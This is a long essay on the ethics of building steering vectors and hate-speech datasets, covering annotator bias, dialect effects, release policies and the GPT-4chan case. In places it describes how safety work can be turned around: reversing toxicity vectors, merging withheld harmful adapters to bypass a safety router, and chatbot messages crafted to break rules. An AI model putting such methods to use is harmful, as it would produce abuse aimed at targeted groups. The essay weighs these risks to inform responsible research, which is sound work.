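Removing usernames gives limited protection, because a search for the exact words can lead back to the original. Perrigo traced one passage in the OpenAI project to an erotica website by searching for its text. Some research also needs to track who wrote what. Hong and colleagues studied whether the author of a hateful comment returned to the conversation after someone replied, so their data had to link comments by the same person.

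An author may later ask a team to remove a post. For a steering vector this is easy, since the team can delete the text and compute the average again. If the hateful half has n texts with mean activation m, removing a text with activation x changes the mean by

(m − x) / (n − 1)

Removing one text from a set of 1,500 moves the mean by less than a thousandth of the distance between that text and the mean. The vector therefore depends very little on any one author. Removing a text from a model's pretraining is much harder, because the model would have to be retrained without it.

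Old text avoids some of these problems. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) uses public-domain books and newspapers, mostly from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, whose authors are long dead. But insults have changed since then, so a vector built from such text might miss current ones.

### Who decides what counts as hateful

Groups targeted by hateful text may have no say in how researchers define it. Hee and colleagues started from a collection of memes selected under Facebook's rules on hate speech. Four annotators then explained in writing why the memes were hateful. The memes targeted 54 groups, including 34 nationalities, so the annotators could belong to only a few of them. The annotators looked up unfamiliar slurs on Wikipedia and in Hatebase, an online database of such terms.

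The four annotators later rated the relevance of each other's explanations at 4.81 out of 5 on average. They agreed with one another, but the people attacked in the memes might have given different explanations.

Annotators had more influence in *Directed Social Regard*, where they helped the researchers refine the definitions and work through difficult cases. The *HarmPot* researchers decided to release every annotator's labels rather than force agreement. Separate labels matter when a member of the targeted group is outvoted. If two annotators miss a coded insult that the third recognises, a majority vote puts the text in the civil half of the contrast set. With separate labels and some information about who gave them, a later team could compute the vector from the third annotator's judgements instead.

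Labelling hateful text is likely to hurt members of the targeted group most, because the text is about them. It might be fairer to pay them to help write the definitions and check a small sample, while other people label the rest.

### How biased labels reach the vector

Labelling mistakes affect some groups more than others. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used collections marked tweets by African Americans as offensive up to twice as often as tweets by others. Annotators were less likely to mark a tweet in African American English as offensive when they were made aware of its dialect. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* warns that some of its own annotators may not have known that African Americans use reclaimed slurs among themselves without hostility.

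Filters can make similar mistakes without any annotators. The makers of C4, the clean corpus in the 4chan experiment, removed every document containing any word on a list of obscenities. Arnett and colleagues found that "bitch", a word on such lists, always meant a female animal in one of their newspaper collections. A classifier they tested was too sensitive to capital letters and words such as "army". They also cite earlier work showing that blocking pornography removes text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people.

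Consistent labelling errors add an unwanted direction to the vector, as a second trait does in a corrupted contrast set. Suppose that hateful texts contain 1 unit of a direction for hate, f, and texts in a dialect contain 1 unit of a direction for that dialect, d. The difference of means is then

v = (h_T − h_C)f + (p_T − p_C)d

Here h_T and h_C are the shares of texts labelled toxic and civil that are truly hateful, and p_T and p_C are the shares written in the dialect. The vector contains some of the dialect direction whenever the dialect is more common under one label than the other.

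For example, suppose a dataset has 900 comments in standard English and 100 in the dialect, and 10 per cent of each group are truly hateful. The annotators catch all the hateful comments, but they also mark as toxic 10 per cent of the harmless comments in standard English and 20 per cent of the harmless comments in the dialect.

| | Labelled toxic | Labelled civil |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 171 | 729 |
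| Dialect | 28 | 72 |
| Share in the dialect | 14% | 9% |
| Share truly hateful | 50% | 0% |

The vector is about 0.50f + 0.05d. A coefficient of −2 removes one unit of hatefulness and also moves the activation 0.10 units away from the dialect. The same arithmetic applies if d stands for a reclaimed word or the mention of a minority. If "gay" appears mostly in insults in the collected text, subtracting the vector would make the model less likely to mention gay people at all.

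One remedy is to put the same share of dialect text in both halves, which makes the second term of the formula zero even if some labels are still wrong. ToxiGen does the same for mentions of minorities by balancing toxic and benign statements. But rewriting hateful comments as civil ones could make the problem worse if the model that rewrites them also turns the dialect into standard English. In the example, the civil half would then contain no dialect, and the unwanted part of the vector would grow from 0.05d to 0.14d.

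Tests of older detoxification methods suggest that this risk is real. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found that these methods made models particularly worse at handling language used by marginalised groups, and traced the damage to accidental patterns in the toxicity data. Steering is a different technique, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but it uses the same kind of data. A team can check for the damage by measuring perplexity on harmless text in each dialect with and without the vector. An average over all prompts could hide the problem, because only a small share of them would be in a minority dialect.

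### What machine-written text changes

Machine-written contrast sets mostly avoid using people's real posts, though a collection like ToxiGen still starts from sentences that people wrote. People still have to read at least a sample to check that the text is hateful in the intended way.

Models can also do much of the labelling. Arnett and colleagues had people label only 15 passages, which they used to choose a model and refine its instructions. The model, Llama 3.1, then labelled 2 million samples in nine languages. They also tried Claude 3 Haiku, which tended to rate text as more toxic than people did, and GPT-3.5, which tended to rate it as less toxic. Fifteen passages are enough to reveal large differences like these, but far too few to show whether the chosen model labels text fairly across all dialects and groups.

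Using a model in this way can also hide who decided what counts as hateful. DeStein, for example, relied on Perspective to select its toxic texts. If the people who labelled Perspective's training comments treated a dialect as rude, harmless text in that dialect could end up in the toxic half even if no annotator on the project made a mistake. The affected groups would have no more say than before and would find it harder to know whom to ask for a correction.

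Less labelling also means less paid work. The Nairobi labellers lost income when their project ended, and automation could have the same effect on others who depend on such jobs. That loss is a reason for companies to offer other work at the same pay when they stop labelling, but it hardly justifies making people read abuse unnecessarily.

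## What research teams publish, restrict and withhold, and what followed

Research teams usually explain their release decisions in an ethics statement near the end of a paper, often in a few sentences. These statements show which risks a team considered and what it promised to do about them, but not whether it kept its promise or whether any restrictions helped, so it also helps to track what happens to a dataset after its release.

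The works compared here show some of the choices teams have made, but not how common each choice is.

Five of them concern steering or something close to it. Konen and colleagues built vectors for sentiment, emotion and style, and DeStein computes toxicity vectors from text the model itself writes. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) reduced toxicity by steering only a random share of tokens. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained add-on parts of a model on harmful answers and then taught the model to combine them into safe ones. In *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) made 5,000 hateful and harmless memes and used 500 of them to train steering vectors that help a model detect hate.

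The other works supply material for training or testing classifiers. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues, 2025) presents U-PLEAD, a large set of artificial posts. *TOXICCHAT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains labelled messages that people had sent to a chatbot. Meta AI's announcement of its *hateful memes challenge and data set* describes an older meme collection. *Learning from the Worst* (2021) contains posts that annotators wrote to fool a classifier, and *HateModerate* (2023) tests classifiers against Facebook's rules on hate speech.

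| Work | What the team built | Source material | Release | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konen and colleagues | Style vectors | Yelp reviews, Reddit comments, Shakespeare | No limits stated | Could aid harassment, but could also reduce harmful output |
| DeStein | Toxicity vectors | Text the model wrote | No limits stated | Could produce offensive text; asks for responsible use |
| Eshraghi and colleagues | A method for steering some tokens | RealToxicityPrompts | No new toxic data; no slurs against groups in the printed examples | Printing slurs would do more harm than good |
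| Hashemzadeh and colleagues | Add-on weights trained on harmful answers | A public safety dataset | Code, but not the unsafe weights | To avoid making harmful capabilities more accessible |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Memes, and vectors for detecting hate | Images from public websites | Link to the dataset; gated access promised for memes and vectors | Could help people evade filters or produce targeted hate |
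| Calabrese and colleagues | 364,261 artificial posts | Phrases from labelled real posts | On request, with a declaration of intent | To prevent misuse |
| Lin and colleagues | 10,166 labelled messages | A public chatbot demo | Download link; request form promised | Urgent need outweighs the risk |
| Meta AI | Hateful and harmless memes | Examples created for the dataset | Researchers only, under terms of use | To prevent misuse |
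| *Learning from the Worst* | Posts that fool classifiers | Annotators' own writing | Public | Too small to matter |
| *HateModerate* | Tests based on Facebook's rules | Labelled examples | Public | Too small to matter |

None of these teams said it would keep a hateful contrast set from everyone. Most of the steering teams had little to withhold, because they used public or model-written text. The same is true of Lyu and colleagues, who restricted their toxicity vectors.

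### Naming the risk and publishing anyway

Konen and colleagues warn that their method may produce hateful sentences about a specific person. They say people could use it for targeted harassment, inflating positive reviews, or faking statements in a real person's style, but could also use it to reduce harmful output. They propose no limits on who may use it in their ethics statement.

One of their sample texts suggests that restricting hateful data would not have removed the risk. They computed a vector from negative Yelp reviews, not hate speech, and asked the model for an anecdote about a holiday. With the vector added, the model described people on a beach calling the narrator an apparently invented racist name and then attacking the narrator. A model pretrained on text about racism can apparently write about it when a vector pushes the model towards unpleasantness in general.

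The DeStein team also recognises that people could use its method to produce offensive text. It calls for responsible use but describes no measure to bring that about.

Eshraghi and colleagues discuss the risk in more detail. Their method randomly adds or omits the steering vector before each token. In Llama 3.1-8B, steering about half the tokens achieved over 95 per cent of the toxicity reduction that came from steering all of them. In Gemma-2 2B, the writing became less fluent as the share of steered tokens rose.

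Eshraghi and colleagues acknowledge that someone could reverse the direction to produce toxic text. They argue that this is true of every steering method, and that anyone misusing theirs would need access to the model's activations and a trained sparse autoencoder. The second point is sound, but the first leaves out that their method preserves fluency. The toxic summaries of Braun and colleagues tended to collapse into repeated words, which gave some protection against misuse. The new method could weaken that protection if it works equally well in reverse. Eshraghi and colleagues did not try adding toxicity, but they did use the method to add fear and sadness to a model's writing.

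They also left out sample outputs with slurs against particular groups, because they judged that the scientific value of printing them was too small to justify the harm. The paper prints other offensive samples under a warning. Leaving out the slurs protects readers, who don't need to see them to understand the results, but it does nothing to prevent misuse.

*Learning from the Worst*, which contains about 40,000 entries, and *HateModerate* both defend publication by arguing that their datasets are too small to matter. That is reasonable if the worry is that someone will train a new model on them. But steering can work with 100 pairs of texts or fewer, so even a small dataset could be enough for that. A better defence would be that similar sentences are already public.

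The impact statement for the 4chan experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues mentions only benefits. Yet a developer who trained on 4chan text but skipped the later steering or training would end up with a more toxic model, and an impact statement is the obvious place to warn about that.

### Unsafe weights and the NeurIPS safeguards question

Hashemzadeh and colleagues withheld part of their model. They started from Mistral-7B, an open model without safety training, and a public collection of harmful answers in categories such as discrimination, insulting behaviour and cybercrime. For each category they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model responds. The largest version of their system has 18 adapters, all trained on harmful answers.

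They then froze the adapters and trained a router on 800 safe and informative answers written by GPT-4. For each token, the router selects two adapters at each layer and sets how strongly to apply each. GPT-4o judged 17.4 per cent of Mistral-7B's answers safe, compared with 90.8 per cent for the system with 18 adapters.

The harmful knowledge stays in the adapters, so anyone with the adapters' weights could bypass the router, or merge an adapter into the base model, and get a model trained to give harmful answers. Hashemzadeh and colleagues therefore don't release those weights, and they call this their main safeguard against such tampering.

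Withholding the adapters is a modest safeguard. The base model and the harmful answers are public, and the paper gives the training settings and links to the code, so a capable reader could train the adapters again. Someone intent on misuse might not bother, because Mistral-7B already gives unsafe answers to more than four in five of the test questions. Researchers who want to check the results have to repeat the training.

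The experiment also doesn't show whether the adapters needed harmful text. A smaller system with four adapters trained on harmful answers gave safe replies about 83 per cent of the time in the matching categories. When the researchers trained the adapters on 8,000 safe answers instead, the figure rose to about 88 per cent and the replies became more informative. With only 800 safe answers, it was 73 per cent. Hashemzadeh and colleagues don't claim that harmful text works better than harmless text on the same subjects. They used harmful text because it is abundant, while good safe answers are expensive to collect.

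NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, has authors attach a completed checklist to their papers. One question is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models or scraped datasets. Hashemzadeh and colleagues answered "N/A", saying that the paper "poses no such risks". Just before the checklist, they say they are withholding the adapters to avoid making harmful capabilities more accessible.

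The "N/A" answer is defensible on a narrow reading, because the question is about what a team releases and this team withheld the most dangerous part, the weights. But the checklist's guidelines reserve "N/A" for papers that pose no such risks, and withholding the weights is the kind of safeguard the question covers.

The question fits steering research poorly. A team that uses public text and releases only code has no new dataset or model to protect, so it could answer "N/A" in good faith even if its paper explains how to make a model more hateful. The answer is therefore weak evidence of whether the team considered misuse, and its ethics statement is a better guide.

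### A meme collection described as both public and gated

Bhaskar and colleagues designed their memes to show why a classifier fails. They began with 500 memes that use 25 devices, such as sarcasm, disguised spelling and visual metaphor. Some devices are harmless, including replies that oppose hate. They then made ten versions of each meme, changing only the community it refers to. If a classifier catches the version about one community but misses the one about another, the difference must come from the change of community.

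The researchers trained one steering vector for each layer of a model that reads both images and text. Training adjusted the vectors until the first word of the model's answer matched the correct label, hateful or not hateful. Training also pushed the model towards the answer it would give after seeing 32 labelled examples.

The vectors helped some models much more than others. On a 0-to-100 score that weights the hateful and harmless classes equally, a classifier that called every test meme hateful would get 40. With the vectors, Qwen-3 rose from 46.0 to 72.8 and InternVL-3.5 rose from 46.8 to 52.5.

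Reversing these vectors would probably make the model mislabel memes, since training targeted only the first word of its answer. Nothing in the experiment suggests that reversing them would make the model write hateful text. The memes are the greater concern, because they show how to aim the same joke at ten different groups. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that people could use their work to evade moderation filters or generate highly specific hate speech.

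In the paper's introduction, the researchers write that they are making the dataset and code public to the research community, and they link to both. But in the ethics section, they write that the memes and vectors "will not be made entirely public". They promise access only to vetted researchers and people who work in trust and safety, all of whom must agree not to redistribute the material or use it maliciously.

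Both statements could be true, because Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset, lets teams require an access request for files while leaving the page visible. On 7 September 2026, the site's entry for *FBHM* (2026) listed one linked dataset and no models. The entry does not show whether people have to apply for the dataset. The vectors may not have been available there yet, but Hugging Face lists only models whose descriptions cite the paper, so the entry could have omitted them.

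Restricting access to the memes would still leave some sensitive information public. The paper reports which devices caused classifier errors most often and which still caused them after steering. That list could help people evade a filter or improve one. Withholding it would have removed much of the paper's value.

Copyright, as well as the risk of misuse, can be a reason to limit access. Bhaskar and colleagues took the underlying images from public websites and rely on fair use, an exception in copyright law, for non-commercial research. Their fair use claim would be harder to defend if anyone could download the collection for any purpose.

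### Text available on request

Calabrese and colleagues generated far more hateful text than a steering vector requires. They wanted classifiers to learn that calling people terrorists is derogatory whoever the target, even though real posts mostly direct the insult at Muslims. They grouped similar labelled phrases from real posts, then used grammatical rules to pair each target with each kind of insult equally often.

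An uncensored language model, Vicuna-30B, drafted a post for each combination, and GPT-3.5-Turbo made the drafts more fluent. The team then discarded the roughly 5 per cent of posts that lacked the required phrases. Many of the remaining 364,261 posts combine groups and insults that rarely occur together in real life.

The artificial posts helped classifiers handle unseen combinations. Replacing three-quarters of the real training data with these posts raised classification scores by about 3 points, to around 50 out of 100. Models that also had to mark the target and the insult within each post improved more, from about 23 to 45 on a separate measure.

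Calabrese and colleagues offer the data, code and trained models to people who request them and state their intended use. This creates a record of who has the data and may deter people acting on impulse, but it relies on applicants telling the truth. Their licence, CC BY-NC-SA, normally lets recipients share material for non-commercial purposes, whereas the agreement proposed for the meme collection forbids redistribution.

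A determined misuser could also generate similar posts without asking. The paper sets out the grammar, names the models and describes how the researchers prompted them. Calabrese and colleagues report that they needed no sophisticated tricks to obtain hateful text. When they made a related test set, GPT-3.5-Turbo tried to turn hateful posts into harmless ones only 29 per cent of the time. They present this as evidence of weak safeguards in existing models.

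The messages in ToxicChat are harder to replace, because people typed them into a public demo of the Vicuna chatbot over two weeks in 2023. About 720 of the 10,166 messages were toxic, including about 180 that tried to trick the chatbot into breaking its rules. The demo's operators had told users on its website that they might distribute the conversations under an open licence. The researchers labelled the messages themselves instead of hiring annotators, in case some still contained personal information, and removed any such information they found.

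Before publishing, Lin and colleagues weighed two risks against the urgent need for better safety measures. Someone could train a toxic model on the messages, or study them to find wording that gets past filters trained on the same data. But several popular chatbots had no safety measures or relied on tools that worked badly for this kind of text. At its recommended threshold, Perspective caught only 2.7 per cent of the toxic messages.

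The ToxicChat experiments support the claim that the data were useful. A small classifier scored 72 out of 100 after training on ToxicChat, but no more than 52 after training on any of six earlier collections. The test favoured ToxicChat because the test messages came from the same demo as its training data, but the researchers wanted filters to improve in those conditions. Few of the other teams compare a specific risk with a measured benefit.

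Lin and colleagues concluded that the benefits of releasing their dataset outweighed the risks. They report having released it, give a download link, and promise to add a request form as a further safety measure. A form added after release can control later downloads, but it can't recover copies people already have.

González-Pizarro and Zannettou (2022) describe their dataset for detecting hateful content in a public record on Zenodo, a research archive. The record includes citation details, but people must request access to the files, which include images.

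Restrictions like these also depend on what recipients do with their copies. Meta AI limited its hateful memes to researchers who accepted terms on using, storing and handling them, with strict rules against sharing. By May 2024, a Hugging Face page called *hateful_memes*, from the account neuralcatcher, listed a folder of images and files for training and testing that someone had uploaded more than a year earlier. The page included a licence file, but it is unclear whether Meta had approved the copy. If Meta had not, the restriction had failed within about three years of the dataset's release in 2020.

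### The 4chan archive and GPT-4chan

Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) published the 4chan archive without such restrictions, alongside their paper *Raiders of the Lost Kek*. The archive contains about 134.5 million posts from the forum's Politically Incorrect board, written between June 2016 and November 2019. 4chan deletes old threads, so the archive preserved posts that researchers could no longer get from the site. The team added toxicity scores and hoped the collection would help people study both the forum and language more generally.

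In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about machine learning, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on the archive and named the result GPT-4chan. He then had bots use it to post on the same board without revealing that they were bots, and he published the model on Hugging Face.

Kilcher described the project as a prank and light-hearted trolling. He argued that users of the board already expected bots and offensive language, so the posts had done them little harm. He also pointed out that GPT-4chan scored higher than the original GPT-J on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

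Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University wrote an open letter condemning Kilcher, and hundreds of researchers and practitioners signed it. Liang and Reich put the number of deceptive posts at over 30,000. They accept that there can be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it. They mainly object that Kilcher deployed the model on people who did not know they were reading a machine's output.

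Hugging Face first restricted access to GPT-4chan and then disabled downloads. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company did not support the experiment. By then people had downloaded the model, and copies remained available elsewhere.

Kilcher's defence is stronger for the posts than for releasing the model. People reading that board would have seen much the same language without him, though they had not agreed to take part in an experiment. But anyone who downloaded the model could use it on a school forum or in messages to a particular person, where the argument about what 4chan users expect would not apply. The TruthfulQA score doesn't reduce this concern, because a model can answer factual questions well and still write abuse.

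Researchers later used 4chan text to study how to reduce toxicity, in the pretraining experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues and the rewriting experiment in *Generative Data Refinement*. A shared archive saves other teams from collecting new posts and lets them repeat an experiment on the same ones.

### What one case can show

The same public archive has supplied both a hateful chatbot and research on making models less hateful, but its history doesn't show how often either happens. Kilcher's project became known because he publicised it, whereas someone who trained a model for private harassment would have good reason to hide it. Researchers normally cite the data they use, so counting the known uses would overstate how common research is relative to misuse.

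It is also uncertain what would have happened if Papasavva and colleagues had restricted the archive. Kilcher could have collected new posts from the forum, though collecting that many would have taken much longer. He might also have applied for access and received it, since he had a machine learning background and could have described a plausible research purpose. A signed agreement might have discouraged him from deploying the model, or given the team grounds to object if he did.

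The case is less informative about contrast sets, because Kilcher fine-tuned a model on millions of threads to imitate the forum, which a few hundred sentences could not achieve. A small contrast set could still help someone steer a model towards toxicity, but they would rely much more on what the model had already learned in pretraining.

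## The case for and against publishing

A team deciding what to do with its own data has to estimate how much a release would add to other people's ability to cause harm and to protect against it, because past releases can't settle the question. The team can release everything, release it only to approved applicants, release the code or the vector without the text, or withhold all three. Each policy has defenders. One objection to publishing hateful text is that its reappearance may injure the people it describes, even if nobody misuses it.

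### How much researchers think about misuse

In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) asked people who work in natural language processing, the field that builds and studies language software, how they deal with misuse. Their anonymous online survey had 23 questions and ran from April to June 2022. They advertised it on Twitter, Reddit and professional mailing lists. The results cover only the 48 of 256 participants who completed it.

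Of the respondents, 77 per cent called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse, 31.8 per cent said they did nothing, which was the most common answer. Another 22.7 per cent tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Respondents mostly discussed misuse while planning a project or writing it up, and less after submitting the paper, when other people start downloading the data.

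These figures are rough because nearly all the respondents worked in Europe or North America. People interested in the topic of misuse were also probably more likely to finish the survey, which would make the field look more concerned than it is.

Respondents also rated how easily people could misuse work in their own area, on a scale from 1 to 5. Text generation averaged 3.8, and interpretability, the study of how models work inside, averaged 3.0. Steering belongs to both areas, so a team that thinks of its vector as a finding about a model's internals may underestimate what the vector can do to the model's output.

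Kaffee and colleagues define dual use more narrowly than most, as the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. This covers reversing a safety vector to insult people, but not a vector that makes a model worse at African American English, because nobody intends that harm. They also propose a checklist of eight questions for authors, including whether anyone could use the work to harm or oppress marginalised groups. The answer for a toxicity vector is plainly yes, but the checklist gives little help with what to do next.

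*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a later study of security research on language software, reports that most authors still raise misuse as an afterthought, if at all. It recommends planning to minimise harm throughout a project. A team that did so when building steering vectors would decide whether it needs real posts before collecting any.

*Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) reports 23 replies from a research group whose mailing list has 400 to 500 members. One respondent rejected the whole question, calling it ridiculous to ask about harmful effects because a creative person can find them for matches or a hammer. This is true of tools in general, but it doesn't help a team choose between releases that would be more or less useful to a misuser.

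### Attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to compare those degrees. They call people who would misuse a result attackers and people who would prevent the misuse defenders. They ask whether attackers could get the knowledge without the publication and whether attackers could apply it. They ask the same two questions about defenders, and also how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

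Publishing a result most helps people who can apply it but could not have found it alone. Suppose that 1,000 people want to make an open model abusive. If 900 of them can't change a model's activations and 60 can already build a vector from public comments, a published vector would help the remaining 40. A program that installed the vector with one click would also help many of the 900. The marginal risk therefore depends on the form of the release as well as its content.

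AI systems that do research could raise or lower these numbers. Publication adds less if an agent can build a vector from a plain description, but more if an agent can install a published vector for a novice. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes the balance between attack and defence as unsettled and notes that no public benchmark measures it for agents working on their own.

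Researchers often defend openness by comparison with computer security, where publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders. The software's maker can write a fix within weeks and send it to every user automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. It let someone with a key to one room work out the key to the whole building, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. They argue that much misuse of AI is more like the lock flaw, because it exploits social habits that no update can fix. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research increases misuse in a significant fraction of cases.

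A better filter is something like a patch for hate speech. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) relies on this idea in its case for publishing GAHD, a German hate speech dataset that includes examples written to fool a classifier. Attackers could study the dataset to evade moderation, but they would probably find only weaknesses that publication had already revealed to defenders. This reasoning holds for a large platform that retrains its filter, but publication does little to protect a small forum without technical staff, and nothing to protect someone who receives abuse in unfiltered private messages.

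It is harder to say whether a team may consider what is already public when deciding whether to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe rule out the common excuses that another group will soon publish the same thing and that the existing literature makes the new contribution small. They ask what rule a researcher would want the whole field to follow. This matters because 20 teams could each truthfully claim that their own dataset adds little to the other 19, even though all 20 together add a great deal.

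That argument is persuasive about releases the field could still prevent, but less so about text that nobody can recall. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (2024), a review of datasets of hateful communication, found 251 whose makers offered access, including on request, and could reach 230 of them. No policy adopted now would remove the existing copies. A sensible baseline for marginal risk therefore includes permanently public text, but not text that other teams might publish next year.

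### Open release

The strongest argument for releasing everything is that a safety claim needs checking by people who did not make it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten papers on making AI systems safe. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, and only one met the study's standard for transparency. One person did all the coding, and with so small a sample, the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 27.8 per cent. Even that would be low for work that other people rely on for safety.

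A steering vector needs this kind of check because its errors are hard to see. An outsider needs the text, not just a toxicity score in a paper, to recompute the vector without a few strange comments, compare dialects across the two halves of the dataset, or look for a second trait the vector may have picked up.

Publishing a dataset lets outsiders check it for hateful text. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) audited LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, two public collections of captioned images used to train image models, by running a hate speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from the first and 12.8 million from the second. The classifier flagged 0.298 per cent of the LAION-400M sample and 0.344 per cent of the LAION-2B-en sample as hateful, targeted or aggressive, which implies roughly 8 million such captions in the whole of LAION-2B-en. The makers of the collections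 had checked the images but had not analysed the captions this way. Google and OpenAI kept comparable collections closed, so outsiders could not run the same test on them.

Birhane and colleagues knew of no research on how the classifier's accuracy varies across kinds of English, so the count may include harmless captions in some dialects. But other researchers can repeat the audit with a better classifier, because the captions are public. Birhane and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found racial bias in every hate speech dataset it examined. If a team withholds its labels, readers have to trust that its dataset doesn't have the same bias.

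Labels also need outside scrutiny because there may be no single correct definition of hate speech. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of how researchers define the term, treats the variety of definitions as unavoidable and recommends that dataset makers document their assumptions. Even with a written definition, readers need the labelled text to see how annotators applied it.

Open release also gives small teams the same materials as large companies. Restricting access concentrates power, as *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) acknowledges in its discussion of sensitive research. But an open dataset can still be too large for a small team to audit. Downloading LAION-2B-en took 6.2 terabytes of storage, and Birhane and colleagues had the resources to examine only a sample. A contrast set is small enough to email, so a student with one graphics card could check all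 of it.

Releasing material is not a sign of carelessness. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on using language models to attack computer systems, half of which came with source code or prompts. Researchers recognised that their work was dual use in 70 per cent of the papers that released material, compared with 44 per cent of the rest. Publication venues could explain part of the difference, since those that require an ethics statement may also encourage researchers to release code.

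The best argument against open release is that all these benefits are real but can be achieved without it. Checking the labels takes a few dozen competent people, whereas a public download makes the data available to everyone, including people who will never check anything. Public release also can't be undone, and the people named in the posts have no say in it.

### Gated release

That reply supports gating the data behind a request form. The researchers who need hateful text can usually identify themselves, explain their purpose and wait a week. The form stops impulsive misuse, keeps out web scrapers, and gives the team a list of people to contact if someone in the data asks for a post to be removed.

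*Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), a survey and practical guide, recommends controlled access to raw datasets under responsible licences, partly because others may be able to identify people in anonymised data from demographic details. Navaie proposes a scale of four levels of disclosure, with a procedure for judging hazardous information, so that a team has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

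Few teams that share their data seem to make people register or ask for it first. *From Emotion to Expression* (2026) reviewed 37 datasets for studying fear speech, which stirs up fear, often of a particular group. Of the 26 that offered some form of access, 23 used a direct link, two a registration page and one a contact form.

A gate fails as soon as one approved person passes on a copy. If each recipient has an independent chance p of leaking the data, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is

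1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 per cent, the chance of a leak is 18 per cent with 20 recipients and 87 per cent with 200. The real value of p is unknown, but the formula shows that a gated dataset becomes less likely to stay private as more researchers receive it.

Gated release can also fail by shutting out legitimate researchers. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* found 21 datasets inaccessible because of wrong or expired links, and a request form needs more upkeep than a link. If a doctoral student handles the requests and then leaves the university, the data becomes unavailable even though no one decided to withhold it. A library or data archive could keep the form running longer.

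A stricter version, structured access, lets people use sensitive material without receiving it. *Agentic Economies* describes monitored online services that verify users' identities and record what they do. For a contrast set, the host could run an applicant's code on the comments and return only summary figures, such as the share of mislabelled comments in each dialect. This prevents ordinary copying, but somebody has to pay for the server and check its output. It also weakens the audit, because a person who can't read the comments may not know what to look for. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites work arguing that outside evaluators miss more problems when limits are placed on them.

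### Code or vectors without the text

The main advantage of releasing the code, the vector or both without the text is that a team can give others a working tool without making them read abuse or republishing anyone's posts. Readers can apply the vector to an open model and measure toxicity, fluency and refusals, or run the code on comments they already have.

Hartmann and colleagues did something similar in their review of Perspective API. They released the service's scores for 77 public toxicity and hate speech datasets, with an identifier for each record but no text. Anyone who wants the text has to get it from the original source under the original conditions. They acknowledge that some social media records may no longer be available, so later researchers may be unable to recover all the scored text.

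This policy is weak because it withholds the most repellent artefact, the hateful text, but releases the easiest one to apply, the steering vectors. Without the text, outsiders also can't explain what they find. If a vector makes a model avoid the word "gay", they can measure the effect but can't tell whether a labelling error, an unbalanced sample or the model itself caused it.

Publishing the prompts solves much of this problem for a machine-written contrast set, because others can use them to generate new text and see whether the same fault appears. A set of real posts has no equivalent to the prompts.

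### Full withholding

The case for withholding everything starts from the fact that a release can't be undone. A team that is unsure how dangerous its material is loses some time by waiting, but it can still publish later. The argument is strongest where no good defence exists. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of uranium enrichment research in the 1960s, which would have helped a state to build bombs far more than to survive them.

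*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) applies a conditional form of this policy to its own materials, which include wording that could get around a model's safeguards. The team restricts access to anything people could abuse and withholds it when the risk outweighs the benefit. The team makes that judgment itself, and nobody else can see the evidence.

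Others object that teams are bad at predicting misuse. Kaffee and colleagues recount an argument by Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope (2009) that society should forbid harmful uses of research instead of the research itself, because no one can reliably predict which findings will be harmful. Several of van Miltenburg's respondents wanted more scrutiny and disclosure, and one suggestion he lists is to release as much as possible so that others can criticise it.

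Withholding hateful text to protect people may also expose annotators to more of it. If ten teams each need 500 labelled comments and none will share, annotators have to read 5,000 comments in total when 500 might have been enough.

Publishing also puts researchers at risk. In *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022) report that one paper on online misogyny led to abuse, the exposure of personal details, complaints to funders and attacks by politicians. Withholding a dataset would not have prevented this, since the paper itself drew the attention. Kirk and colleagues advise researchers to warn their employer before publication and remove personal contact details from the web.

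### Whether republishing hate repeats the injury

The harms discussed so far come from what someone does with the material. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives a reason to worry about the text itself. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), he argues that people in a decent society can go about their lives assured that others accept them as members in good standing. A poster saying that some group doesn't belong weakens that group's assurance and shows people who agree that they aren't alone. On this account, displaying the poster in public does harm even if it persuades no one and leads to no violence.

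Kirk and colleagues, citing Waldron, hold that harmful text is a harm in itself as well as a cause of further harm. If they are right, a team that publishes 500 hateful comments may repeat the harm of each one, even if its purpose is to protect people.

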